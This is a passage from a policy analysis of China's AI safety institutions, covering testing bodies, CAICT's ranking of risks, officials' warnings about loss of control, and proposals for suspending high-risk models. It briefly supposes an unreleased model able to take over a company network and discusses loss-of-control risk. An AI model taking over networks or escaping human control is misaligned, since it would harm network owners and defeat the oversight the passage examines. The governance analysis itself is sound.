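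The China AI Safety and Development Association looks less likely to become the national testing body. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad. At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, companies renewed earlier safety commitments under the association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent. Geopolitechs expected a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to take over even the association's diplomatic role. Twenty-nine countries signed the new body's founding agreement in July 2026, and its early agenda focuses on training and infrastructure for developing countries.

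Triolo sees the spread of work among many bodies as deliberate and typical of how Beijing governs strategic technologies. It lets institutes try different methods, and one institute's mistake need not spread to the others. TC260's working group also brings several of these bodies together, with vice-chairs from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a police research institute and the state's information security evaluation centre. If they agree on a test, they are well placed to write it into a standard.

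The division probably helps China develop tests but slows its response to the results. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory found that an unreleased model could take over a company network. The laboratory has no known duty to tell the CAC, and the CAC has no published rule for what to do with the result. CAICT also reports to a different ministry. The simplest remedy would be for the CAC to require a report from an approved laboratory in the large-model filing. The CAC could keep its existing offices and forms, and would need to hire only enough specialists to question the report.

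Two scholars at Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would assess the risks of open models. They would sort models by capability and by how far they could spread, with the strictest treatment for those that could pose a serious threat if used maliciously. They do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but expect this could change quickly if capabilities jump.

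### How high frontier risks rank

The strongest evidence that frontier risks are a rising priority comes from Xi Jinping, who told the conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that works on AI risk, quotes him calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 put almost the same list into its framework two months later. Technical guidance can evidently follow Xi's statements very quickly, but it is much easier to change than a launch procedure.

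Other senior officials have used similar language. Premier Li Qiang warned in June that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. None of these statements changes a company's filing.

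Some of the concern is also about other countries' models or political control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a September essay that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The six risks in his essay included danger to the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). A government worried about American cyberattacks may focus on defending its own networks, which would not require testing Chinese models before launch.

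CAICT's ranking of AI risks is the clearest evidence on the other side. In November 2025, CAICT proposed prioritizing risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China explains that CAICT ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was very severe but unlikely in the near term. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in some industries higher, as a medium priority, because they were already likely.

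This method tends to delay preparation for new dangers until they are close, although CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking may also be out of date. Three months later, CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark, and the incidents in the 2026 framework make the low estimate of likelihood harder to defend.

People who work with the regulators still describe a narrower agenda. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the 2026 conference, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and that the regulators paid comparatively little attention to weapons misuse. Triolo, writing in the same collection, thought the meaning was beginning to change. Both accounts can be right if the safety institutes are moving faster than the officials who approve chatbots. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's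 *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the leadership had put AI safety much higher on the agenda but had not made up its mind.

Graylin also reports that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. This makes the lack of a rule requiring dangerous-capability tests more important, because companies that do little beyond what the law requires will not run the tests without one. As exceptions, Concordia AI reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September and limits on cyber offence in Kimi in October. Several of Graylin's contacts added that shortages of computing power, which American export controls make worse, leave less for testing. This argument suits companies that want the controls lifted, but large agent tests do use a lot of computing power.

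The most far-reaching Chinese proposal comes from Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS, who would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou calls this a "safety valve" and would set strict conditions to prevent abuse. The power would cover models that have never had users, which the CAC cannot block by refusing a filing. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers do not agree on whether a comprehensive AI law is needed, let alone on this provision. To use this power well, the State Council would also need evidence that a particular model was dangerous, and no one in China is yet required to collect that evidence before a launch.
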